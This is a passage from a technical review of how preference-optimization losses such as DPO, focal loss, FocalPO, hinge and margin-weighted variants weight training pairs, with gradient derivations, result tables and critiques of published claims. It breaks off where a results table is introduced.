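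InternLM2 has two entries at 0 because its slope jumps there. The squared-loss row looks odd because the shares measure the size of the updates and ignore their direction. Easy pairs dominate the row, but their updates shrink the margins. A model trained with this loss from the start would rarely reach a margin of 4.

Focal loss and the hinge both remove the easy pairs, but focal loss with g = 2 moves the gradient from near-ties to misranked pairs, while the hinge does the opposite. A developer who wants more focus on hard pairs has to decide which kind, because noisy near-ties and confidently wrong rankings call for different treatment. Focal loss also changes the probabilities that a fully trained model converges to, which the next section discusses.

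### Turning focal loss around

*FocalPO* turns the emphasis toward correctly ranked pairs, because DPO rarely corrects misranked ones. Its inventors first put a negative exponent into focal loss, which gives −(1 − p)^(−g) × log p. In their experiments this often produced invalid gradients, so they replaced it with

loss = −p^g × log p

They call the replacement an approximation, but the two losses weight pairs differently. The first leaves badly misranked pairs at nearly their standard weight and raises the weight of easy ones. The second lowers the weight of misranked pairs and leaves the weight of easy ones almost unchanged.

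Differentiating the second loss in the same way as before gives

gradient weight = p^g × (1 − p) × (1 + g log p)

The paper describes this weight as a bell-shaped curve that peaks near a margin of zero and is lower for both correctly ranked and badly misranked pairs. All its main experiments use g = 0.05. At that setting, however, the formula gives the most weight to clearly misranked pairs. The peak is at a margin of about −2.25, where the model gives the chosen response a 10% chance of winning.

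| Loss | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 | Shares of easy / near-tie / misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 6 / 50 / 44% |
| FocalPO, g = 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 7 / 53 / 40% |
| FocalPO, g = 0.42 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.018 | 18 / 77 / 6% |
| FocalPO, g = 1 | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.017 | 31 / 39 / 30%, misranked pairs reversed |

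In the invented batch, FocalPO at g = 0.05 lowers the misranked pairs' share of the gradient by 4 percentage points. Most of that goes to the near-ties, and about 1 point goes to the easy pairs. FocalPO lowers the weight of the worst pairs, by about a third at a margin of −4, but it still favours misranked pairs over correctly ranked ones.

A larger g would fit the description better, but once log p falls below −1/g, the term 1 + g log p becomes negative and the update lowers the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's. With g = 1, for example, the loss −p log p is zero both when the model is certain of the right answer and when it is certain of the wrong one, and it peaks in between at p = 0.37. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes a pair with p below 0.37 toward the wrong answer.

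At g = 0.05 the update reverses only at margins below about −20, which are unlikely to occur. At g = 1 it reverses below −0.54, and at g = 2 below 0.43, so even a pair with a margin of 0 moves the wrong way. Centring the bell on a margin of 0 requires a g of about 0.42, which reverses the updates for pairs with margins below −2.3. Some of those pairs may be mislabelled, and reversing their updates would help, but the loss would also reverse the updates for correctly labelled pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

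The reversal goes away if the code treats p^g as a fixed number, because the weight is then p^g × (1 − p), which is never negative. With g = 1 this is p(1 − p), a bell-shaped curve that peaks exactly at 0, where p = 1/2. This weight would come much closer to the behaviour the paper describes than the loss it used.

### FocalPO's results

The main experiments train Llama-3-Instruct 8B on its own responses, ranked by a reward model, and Mistral-Base 7B on UltraFeedback. The comparison includes DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the reference model, adjusts rewards for length and sets a fixed minimum margin. The scores are win rates in percent.

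| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, DPO | 47.5 | 48.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, SimPO | 47.5 | 53.7 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, FocalPO | 49.8 | 54.7 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-Base 7B, DPO | 18.6 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-Base 7B, SimPO | 21.4 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| Mistral-Base 7B, FocalPO | 20.1 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

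FocalPO beats DPO in all six comparisons and SimPO in five, though it never leads SimPO by more than 2.3 points. The only large gain is 6.5 points over DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with the Llama model. The raw win rate is only 2.3 points higher, which suggests that much of the difference comes from shorter answers.

A change of a few percentage points in the gradient shares seems unlikely to produce a gain of that size. For Mistral, the change was probably even smaller. That run used a beta of 0.01, so a margin of −2.25 requires a difference of 225 between the two responses' log-ratios, and at margins close to 0, FocalPO's weights are nearly proportional to DPO's. The learning rate may also have contributed to the gain. For Llama, the researchers tried four learning rates and reported each method's best score. With only one score per method, we can't estimate how much results vary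 between runs. An independent comparison of 20 variants, covered under "Whether these methods improve alignment", includes FocalPO.

FocalPO had mixed effects on other abilities. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the Llama model scored 59.7 after FocalPO and 56.3 after DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 75.7 before preference training, 75.4 after DPO and 72.6 after FocalPO. Mistral scored higher after FocalPO than after DPO on both tests, but its GSM8K score still fell from 38.8 before preference training to 33.0 after FocalPO.

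*FocalPO* also includes an experiment meant to show that emphasising correctly ranked pairs improves results. A model trained with the factor (1 − p)^1, which emphasises incorrectly ranked pairs, did worse than DPO, while one trained with p^0.05, which emphasises correctly ranked pairs, did better. But the two factors differ in strength as well as direction. In the invented batch, (1 − p)^1 shifts the shares to 0 / 46 / 54%, which raises the misranked share by 10 points and nearly eliminates the easy pairs. The factor p^0.05 lowers the misranked share by 4 points.

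The result could therefore mean that emphasis on misranked pairs is harmful, or that only a strong change is harmful. An emphasis of equal strength would have used (1 − p)^0.05, a loss so close to DPO that every share in the batch stays within 1 point of its value under DPO. Matching the strength with p^1 instead would have reversed the updates of misranked pairs. The comparison with DPO is even less direct because the two focused models shared a learning rate, while DPO ran with its official settings.

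### Eight losses on one reward model

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI, 2024) makes a broader comparison, training Gemma-2-27B on about 80,000 curated pairs with the standard Bradley-Terry loss and seven alternatives. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent. Chat Hard consists of pairs designed to mislead the model.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
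|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| InternLM2's focal loss | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Squared, with a target margin | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
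| Cross-entropy on separate scores | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

No alternative beat the standard loss on average. But the top five are within half a point of one another, and RewardBench has only about 3,000 pairs, so the ranking could easily change in another run. It is safer to conclude that focal and hinge losses made little difference than that they did harm.

The weakest result came from a loss that does not use the margin. It trains the model to give every chosen response a positive score and every rejected response a negative one, regardless of the prompt. Chat accuracy fell by more than 20 points, which is some evidence for keeping the Bradley-Terry comparison, whatever shape the loss has.

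The tempered logarithm loss is −(p^(1 − t) − 1) / (1 − t) with a negative t, and its gradient weight is p^(1 − t) × (1 − p). FocalPO would have the same weight if p^g were treated as a constant and g were above 1. The weight always peaks at a positive margin. With t = −1, for example, it is 0.09 at a margin of 2 and 0.01 at −2, so the loss strongly favours correctly ranked pairs. On the 27B reward model, it gave the best Chat score of all eight losses but lowered Chat Hard by 4 points.

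Focal loss had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, with a slight gain on Chat Hard and a loss of 1.5 points on Chat. Both results are expected from the weights, since a model gets better at the kind of pair its training emphasised. They do not show whether FocalPO's approach is right for DPO, because better ranking in DPO does not always lead to better answers.

The experiment provides limited evidence about focal loss for two reasons. Liu and colleagues had already removed some safety pairs that an early version of the model ranked well, which left fewer easy pairs for focal loss to suppress. About 5,000 training prompts also appeared to overlap with RewardBench. Retraining with the standard loss after removing the overlap raised the average to 94.3, so the overlap did not seem to inflate the score, but the comparison of losses used the original data.

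The data mattered far more than the shape of the loss. With the same model and the standard loss, training on an existing collection of 700,000 pairs gave an average of 88.1, which is 5.7 points lower than training on the curated set. The averages for the seven losses that use the margin differ by at most 1.5 points.

### Hinge losses on a small model

Small models might benefit more from a selective loss, because they have less capacity to spare for pairs they already rank correctly. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, tested this idea on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They compared DPO with a hinge version of it, and did the same for APO, which raises the chosen response's implicit reward and lowers the rejected one's separately. They scored each trained model by its win rate against text-davinci-003,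 an older OpenAI model, on the AlpacaEval prompts.

| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 32.9 | 16.4 |
| DPO | 34.4 | 15.0 |
| DPO with hinge | 34.6 | 16.4 |
| APO | 34.0 | 15.7 |
| APO with hinge | 36.0 | 17.1 |

The hinge versions score higher in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.0 points. Yao and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.7 for each model's result, so none of the differences is clearly larger than chance variation. Under length control, DPO with the hinge only matches the model that had no preference training.

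Yao and colleagues suggest that the hinge reduces the bias toward long answers. In their account, many easy pairs favour the longer response. These pairs soon reach the required margin and stop contributing updates, so the remaining updates come from pairs in which length alone does not determine the preferred response. The idea is plausible, but they did not measure which pairs stopped contributing and leave that test to future work.

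In their own early runs of the hinge version of APO with beta at 0.1, most samples never reached the margin, even late in training. Few pairs would therefore have dropped out, and the hinge would have given nearly all of them the same weight throughout training. This counts against the claim that the hinge helps by concentrating on hard pairs, since any improvement would have come from equal weighting. With beta at 1 or more, pairs did drop out, but so many dropped out early that learning stalled.

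Yao and colleagues' second new loss keeps the logistic curve but cuts the gradient to zero once a pair's loss falls below a threshold. It scored 31.1, and 13.9 with length control, both worse than with no preference training. They suspect that a small model needs the easy pairs to learn basic patterns before it can handle subtle ones. To test this, they propose raising the threshold gradually from zero over the first one or two passes through the data, or replacing the cut-off with a focal-style weight that shrinks the easy pairs' gradient without removing it.

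## When a weight changes the solution and when only the path

A developer can keep the loss function −log sigmoid(m) and multiply each pair's loss by a chosen weight. If training ran to its end under ideal conditions, many of these weights would change the speed and order of learning but not the final model. The weights that do change the optimum are those that depend on which response won.

### The symmetric-weight theorem

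*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) trains a language model with a logistic loss much like DPO's, except that the margin leaves out the reference model and a separate penalty keeps the policy close to it. Each pair can carry an extra weight. The paper proves that this weight does not change where training on the preference loss settles, provided that:

- the weight is positive and symmetric, meaning that it has the same value whichever response won
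- the code treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient
- the Bradley-Terry model holds, and the data are unlimited and cover every pair of responses
- the policy is tabular, with a separately adjustable probability for every response to every prompt.

Under the standard loss, the average push on a single pair is q − p, where q is the true share of annotators who prefer response A and p is the model's probability that A wins. A symmetric weight w scales the pushes from A labels and B labels by the same factor, so the average becomes w(q − p), which is zero at p = q for any w.

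The net gradient from each pair is therefore zero for a policy that matches every true share, whatever the weights. Such a policy exists because, under the Bradley-Terry model, a single set of rewards produces all the shares, and a tabular policy can represent any set of rewards.

Training cannot converge to any other rewards. If the model's rewards are wrong, the model gives the response it overrates most at least its true chance of winning in every comparison, and more than that in some. The gradient from each comparison therefore either lowers this response's reward or is zero. Positive weights can change the size of these gradients but cannot make them cancel. The same argument works for DPO.

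If the code differentiates through the weight instead of treating it as a constant, training can also lower the loss by shrinking the weights of high-loss pairs. This extra gradient term does not vanish at p = q, because even a perfect model has a positive average loss on pairs on which annotators disagree.

The weight the paper tests is smaller for pairs whose responses are both improbable under the policy, and it can vary only between 0.54 and 1.46. Llama 2 7B, trained on AlpacaFarm pairs, beat its own starting point in 61.6% of comparisons when trained with the weight and 60.8% when trained without it. Under length control the figures were 56.3% and 53.2%. A win rate on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the first difference could easily be chance. Long responses have low probabilities, so the weight also favours pairs of short responses, which may be why the gain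 is larger under length control. Any real gain must come from the path that training takes, not from a better optimum, unless one of the theorem's conditions fails.

### Which conditions fail

All the conditions on the data and the policy fail to some degree for a real language model. When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, no set of rewards matches every pair's preference share, and the weights determine which pairs the model fits best. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. With equal weights, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. With a very large weight on the first pair, A's reward ends up 0.85 above B's.

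Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study the same effect through sampling, since a pair sampled twice as often counts twice as much. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's optimum does not depend on the sampling, but they call this invariance fragile. For IPO, they prove that, for some preferences with a consistent order from best to worst, the choice of sampling alone can rank the best response anywhere but last.

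Shared parameters cause problems even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so an update for one pair also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses and a single parameter. The true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the policy starts uniform. Raising the parameter makes the middle response more probable and the best response less probable. The table shows the calculation for beta = 1 and unlimited, correctly distributed labels.

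| | Best response | Middle response | Worst response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, all pairs weighted equally | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, middle-worst pair weighted 10 times | 21% | 47% | 32% | 0.90 |

The tenfold weight is positive and symmetric, but it leaves the policy worse than before training. The heavily weighted pair rewards the model for raising the middle response, which it can only do by lowering the best one. A large language model is much more flexible, but the example shows that a symmetric weight can do harm.

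With finite data and a single label per pair, no finite margin minimizes the loss, so the margins depend on when training stops. A weight that would otherwise affect only the path then also affects the final model, because training stops partway along that path.

### Weights that depend on the label

Now let the weight be a when the label names A and b when it names B. The average push is aq(1 − p) − b(1 − q)p, and it is zero when

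p / (1 − p) = (a / b) × q / (1 − q)

The weights multiply the true odds by a / b. If 70% of annotators prefer A and A labels count double, the model settles at 82% for A, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible policy.

A weighting rule can depend on the label even when the label doesn't appear in its formula. Suppose a model gives response A a 70% chance of being preferred to B. The margin is 0.85 if the annotator chose A and −0.85 if the annotator chose B, so the pair counts as misranked only under the B label. A method that gives misranked pairs extra weight therefore boosts only the B labels, which pulls the model's probability toward one half. A weight that depends only on the size of the margin is symmetric, because it is the same for both labels.

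Focal loss depends on the label in this way. With a true share of 70%, the average logistic loss is lowest at p = 0.70, while focal loss with g = 2 is lowest at about p = 0.58. *FocalPO*, which lowers the weight of misranked pairs, errs slightly in the other direction, with a minimum at about p = 0.72 for its setting of g = 0.05.

### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if its average is lowest only when the predicted probability equals the true one. The logistic loss is strictly proper, but Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that focal loss is not, for any g above 0. With two classes, the prediction that minimizes focal loss is underconfident unless the true probability is 50% or 100%.

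This table gives the margin with the lowest average loss at three true shares.

| True share | Standard | Focal, g = 2 | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.90 |

All four losses pick the right winner, so an accuracy test such as RewardBench would not distinguish them. Focal loss makes every margin about 2.7 times too small. This agrees with Komisarenko and Kull (2024), who show in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* that a fully trained focal model needs its margins multiplied by roughly 0.95g + 0.85. A developer could apply that correction after training. The hinge loss cannot be corrected this way because it gives a near-tie the same margin as a clear win.

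Networks trained with the logistic loss are often overconfident on new data, so the optimum alone does not predict how they behave. Focal loss can offset this overconfidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the best g rose from 0 for their smallest network to 2 for their largest, and to 3 when they cut the training data to a tenth. But on most of 30 further datasets, the standard loss was preferable to focal loss. These were all classification tasks, and it is unknown how far focal loss would offset overconfidence in a reward model.

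### When small margins matter

Underconfidence matters when a reward model's scores are used to train a policy. The best policy in RLHF multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r / beta), so the size of the rewards determines how far the policy moves. For the pair with a 70% share and a beta of 0.1, the correct margin of 0.85 raises the odds of the better response over the other by a factor of about 4,800, while focal loss's margin of 0.32 raises them by a factor of about 24.

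Dividing every reward by 2.7 has the same effect as multiplying beta by 2.7, so a developer who tunes beta for each reward model would largely undo the division. But comparing two reward models at the same beta would partly measure how far the policy can move under each one. The error also persists when developers combine rewards. Adding a focal-trained helpfulness score to a safety score from the standard loss makes helpfulness count for less than they intended. And if the reward model's probabilities serve as soft labels for another model, that model learns the underconfidence too.

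In DPO, the smaller margin goes directly into the policy. A fully trained focal version of DPO stays closer to the reference, as if beta were larger.

### Weights that fade

Researchers have also studied importance weighting in networks that can fit every training label. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a number chosen in advance, often to correct for classes that are too common or too rare. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the more heavily weighted class far more often. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as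 networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

The shape of the logistic loss explains this. At a wide positive margin, sigmoid(−m) is close to exp(−m), so a weight w gives

w × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

Multiplying a pair's loss by w therefore has the same effect as subtracting log w from its margin. A weight of 256 subtracts only 5.5. If the model can fit every label, the margins keep growing, so this fixed offset matters less and less. For linear models, the solution approaches the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples, and that boundary depends on the examples' positions, not their weights.

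Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a theory of the effect for deep networks. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training, as many schemes for hard pairs do. They found that overparameterized networks end up close to the unweighted solution.

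The weights' influence does not always fade. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters restored some of it, probably because the penalty stops the margins from growing. Removing examples from one class also had a lasting effect, so dropping a pair differs from giving it a very low weight. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) restores the influence with a loss that falls off as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. With weighting, this loss gave significantly better results than the standard loss.

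None of these experiments used preference pairs. The closest test is by Sasaki and Sato (2026), who argue in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO has the same bias toward the widest gap. Their proof assumes that the model behaves linearly around its starting point and can rank every pair correctly. They also trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and added up each pair's gradient weight over time. Among 1,000 pairs, the top tenth held 11 to 12% of the total at the first epoch, close to an even spread, and 44 to 52% by the third. The gradient concentrates on a few hard-to-fit pairs within an ordinary training run, as the theory of fading would predict. But they did not give pairs different weights and compare the resulting models, so whether weights fade in DPO remains untested.

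Preference training usually lasts one to three epochs, which is probably too short for the effect of the weights to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to stabilise, while developers normally stop after three or four. This is consistent with the formula above, in which tripling a pair's weight adds log 3, or about 1.1, to its margin. That is a large change when typical margins are 1 or 2 and a negligible one when they are 50.

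In a short run, even a symmetric weight is likely to change the model the developer keeps. Over a single epoch, it acts much like a separate learning rate for each pair, and a benefit seen after that epoch may shrink or disappear with more epochs. A fair test of a weighting scheme would compare the weighted and unweighted models after each epoch, with the average weight kept at 1 so that the scheme does not also change the overall learning rate.

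## Weighting by how strongly one response was preferred

Many preference datasets record how much better the chosen response was rated, but the standard loss does not use this gap. A developer can use it to tell slight preferences from strong ones before training starts, when the model margin is still uninformative. Most methods that use the gap give pairs with wide gaps more influence, but one recent method aims to give them less.

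### A margin or a multiplier

Let d be the rated gap as a number. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted it from the model margin inside the loss:

margin loss = −log sigmoid(m − d), with gradient weight sigmoid(d − m)

A pair's weight falls to one half only when the reward model scores the chosen response d points higher than the rejected one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one version in which d was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

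Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, put the rating outside the logarithm instead:

scaled loss = −d × log sigmoid(m), with gradient weight d × sigmoid(−m)

A pair with d = 3 then counts three times. The table gives the losses Wang and colleagues calculated for both methods, each followed by the gradient weight.

| Loss | Rating d | m = 3 | m = 1 | m = −1 | m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
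| Standard, or scaled with d = 1 | 1 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.31 / 0.27 | 1.31 / 0.73 | 3.05 / 0.95 |
| Margin | 1 | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.50 | 2.13 / 0.88 | 4.02 / 0.98 |
| Margin | 3 | 0.69 / 0.50 | 2.13 / 0.88 | 4.02 / 0.98 | 6.00 / 1.00 |
| Scaled | 3 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 3.94 / 2.19 | 9.15 / 2.86 |

Wang and colleagues criticize the margin loss using a pair with m = 1 and d = 3. The model ranks the two responses correctly, yet the loss is 2.13, and they suspect that such high losses could pull the model away from correct predictions. But the gradient weights are 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss, so both losses weight this pair almost equally.

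The two losses differ more at the ends of the table. At m = −3, the margin loss gives slight and strong preferences almost the same weight, while the scaled loss still gives strong preferences three times the weight of slight ones. At m = 3, a strong preference still has a weight of 0.50 under the margin loss but only 0.14 under the scaled loss. The rating's main effect under the margin loss is therefore to continue training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, while under the scaled loss it is to correct serious mistakes.

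The two losses also lead to different solutions. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A and everyone rates the difference as 3, whichever response they prefer. The correct margin is 0.85. Under ideal conditions the scaled loss settles there, because it gives every annotator's preference the same weight, but the margin loss settles at about 3.3. The scaled loss weights preferences unequally when A's supporters feel more strongly than B's. If 70% call A much better and 30% call B slightly better, the scaled loss triples the odds in A's favour and the model settles at 87.5%. A developer may want strong feelings to count for more, but the sigmoid of the margin then no longer estimates the share of people who prefer A.

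Another reason for scaling, according to Wang and colleagues, is that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones. Giving slight preferences less weight limits the damage from those mistakes, but a wrong label on a supposedly strong preference counts three times.

### The HelpSteer2-Preference experiment

Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses in this dataset. Unless neither response was valid, they had to pick a winner and say whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest ratings and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those ratings differed by more than two points, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. The remaining 6,766 training pairs therefore contain few obvious near-ties.

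The reward models were all built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some started directly from the language model, and others started from a regression model that had learned to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The regression model scored 93.0 on RewardBench by itself.

| Loss | RewardBench, from the language model | RewardBench, from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
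| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Only the scaled loss improved on the regression model. In the runs that started from the language model, its advantage over the standard loss came from Chat Hard (83.5 against 80.3) and safety (93.2 against 90.5), while its reasoning score was lower (96.0 against 97.9). The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, so the larger average weight is unlikely to explain the result. But they reported only one score per loss and used RewardBench itself to choose among saved versions of each model, so a lead of about one point is weak evidence.

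In DPO, the ratings made no clear difference. The standard, margin and scaled versions had length-controlled win rates of 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, all below the model's score of 55.7 before DPO.

How the researchers obtained the comparisons mattered more. They also ran ordinary DPO on pairs built from HelpSteer2's older ratings, for which annotators had scored each response separately. This gave a length-controlled win rate of 32.6%, compared with 40.4% for direct comparisons. Separate scores miss some real preferences. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators who compared them directly still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

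### Gaps from a reward model

If annotators did not record how strong a preference was, a reward model can estimate it. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes offset DPO as using a reward model both to label the pairs and to set the offset. The loss has the same form as Llama 2's, but m is the DPO margin and d comes from the reward model's scores. The offset gives pairs different weights from the first DPO step, when every m is 0 and a reshaped loss would weight them all equally. A pair with d = 3 starts with a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a pair with d = 0.

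Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OPTune*, use a multiplier instead. Their method is for online DPO, in which the policy writes new responses between rounds of training and a reward model ranks them. They argue that reducing two scores to a yes-or-no label throws away the size of the gap, and that pairs with a wide gap reveal more about how to improve. Each pair's DPO loss therefore gets the weight

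sigmoid(b × [r(chosen) − r(rejected)])

where r is the reward model's score and b sets how fast the weight rises. Because the reward model itself picks the chosen response, the gap is never negative and the weight stays between 0.5 and 1. Even the clearest pair counts at most twice as much as a tie, so this is a milder scheme than scaling by 1 to 3.

Chen and colleagues report that training was 1.27 to 1.56 times faster with their method. They attribute the speedup to another part of the method, which generates new responses only for the prompts whose current responses score lowest, so the speedup is not evidence that the weighting helps.

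### Margin-Adaptive DPO

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, starts from the worry that ordinary DPO overfits easy pairs and learns too little from subtle ones. The method has these steps:

1. Train a standard reward model on the preference data.
2. For each pair, compute h, the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. These values stay fixed from then on.
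3. Turn the size of h into a coefficient c, which is above 1 when |h| is below a threshold t and below 1 when |h| is above it.
4. Multiply the pair's DPO loss by sigmoid(c × h) / sigmoid(h). If h is −t or lower, use a weight of 1.

The coefficient is

c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + [(c_max − 1) / (1 − c_min)] × exp(s × (|h| − t)))

The weight falls from about c_max for near-ties toward c_min for wide gaps, equals 1 at the threshold, and falls faster when s is larger. Without the exception in the last step, the weight would become extremely large on pairs where the reward model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one.

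The aim is to train harder on pairs with smaller estimated margins. But the weight also depends on whether the reward model ranks the two responses in the same order as the label. The table uses a threshold of 7 and a c_max of 4, the values Rho used in a test of training stability. The other settings, c_min = 0 and s = 1, are for illustration.

| Size of h | c | Weight if the reward model agrees with the label | Weight if it disagrees |
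|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.97 | 1.34 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 1.05 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 1 |

The amplification is small, with no pair's weight rising above about 1.4 at these settings. The weighting has a much larger effect on pairs where the reward model scores the rejected response moderately higher than the preferred one, giving them almost no weight in training. So a method meant to emphasise hard pairs also filters out many pairs whose labels contradict the reward model's scores.

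Rho shows that under ideal conditions, this filtering makes the policy's margin settle at c × h instead of h. For a pair on which annotators split 73 to 27, h is 1 and the target margin becomes 3.97, so the policy behaves as if they had split 98 to 2.

Rho states the same result for easy pairs, but the exception in the last step makes it false there. Labels that go against a wide gap keep their full weight of 1, which offsets most of the dampening. At h = 10, c × h is only 0.65, but balancing the two labels gives a target of 9.6. Above the threshold, the target is never more than 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) below h.

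Rho tested the method on Reddit posts and their summaries, with 97,712 human-labelled pairs and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both reward model and policy. Gemini 3 Flash compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. The net win rate (wins minus losses) was 31 to 35 points against ordinary DPO, depending on how randomly the models sampled their words, and 2 to 11 points against beta-DPO, which adjusts beta for each batch.

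Rho also ran each half of the scheme alone, measuring net wins over the model before preference training:

| Version | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 42 to 45% |
| Dampening only | 48 to 52% |
| Amplification only | 80 to 83% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from pairs below the threshold. Filtering also happens there, so the experiment can't show whether the policy benefits from giving more weight to subtle preferences or from filtering out doubtful labels.

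Larger targets could also help by acting like a lower beta. Multiplying every target by 4 has the same effect as dividing beta by 4, and a threshold of 7 puts every pair with a predicted chance of winning up to 99.9% in the "hard" group. In a test with beta fixed at 0.1, raising c_max from 2 to 6 raised the net win rate from 39% to 59%, as one would expect if beta had been too high. A lower effective beta cannot explain the whole lead over DPO in the main comparison, because Rho tried beta values down to 0.01 for every method. All the results come from one model family and one task, as Rho acknowledges.

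### Wide gaps or narrow ones

One argument for giving wide-gap pairs more weight is that their labels are more reliable and getting them wrong is a worse mistake. Others favour narrow-gap pairs on the grounds that the model learns the obvious differences anyway, so the remaining useful information is in the subtle ones. Both arguments can hold for the same dataset, and the choice between them depends on how many narrow-gap labels reflect a real preference.

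New annotators could settle that part by relabeling the narrow-gap pairs. If they confirm 70% of the labels, those pairs contain something to learn, but if they confirm 52%, extra weight mostly adds noise. A direct test of the weights would then train on the same pairs with weights that rise with the gap, stay constant or fall with it, keeping the average weight equal and tuning beta for each. It would also need a version that only removes labels that conflict with the reward model's scores, to separate the effect of filtering from the effect of weighting. None of the experiments here includes that comparison.

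*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* compares ways of choosing which pairs to keep, not ways of weighting them. The closest evidence on emphasizing some pairs over others within a dataset comes from Chittepu and colleagues, who tried two ways of setting how often each pair appears.

### Comparing one preference with another

Ratings such as "slightly better" mean different things to different people. Chittepu and colleagues instead ask an annotator to look at two preference pairs and say which shows the stronger preference. In their method, DPO-PoP (for "preference over preferences"), the margin of the weaker pair becomes the offset for the stronger one:

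loss = −log sigmoid(m(stronger) − m(weaker))

Training treats m(weaker) as a constant, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its ranking of the weaker pair. To keep training stable, the researchers limit m(weaker) to between 0 and a fixed maximum and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the policy.

Only the stronger pair in each match-up gets an update, so the choice of match-ups also weights the pairs. If match-ups are random, a pair whose gap is wider than 90% of the others gets about nine times as many updates as one whose gap is wider than 10%. Chittepu and colleagues liken this to scaled Bradley-Terry with an added margin. Their other version, iterative sampling, makes every pair the stronger one in the same number of match-ups.

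They trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, used the dataset's scores to determine which response in each pair was preferred, and repeated each run with six random seeds. The table gives percentages. The win rate against DPO is based on judgments from UltraRM, a larger reward model.

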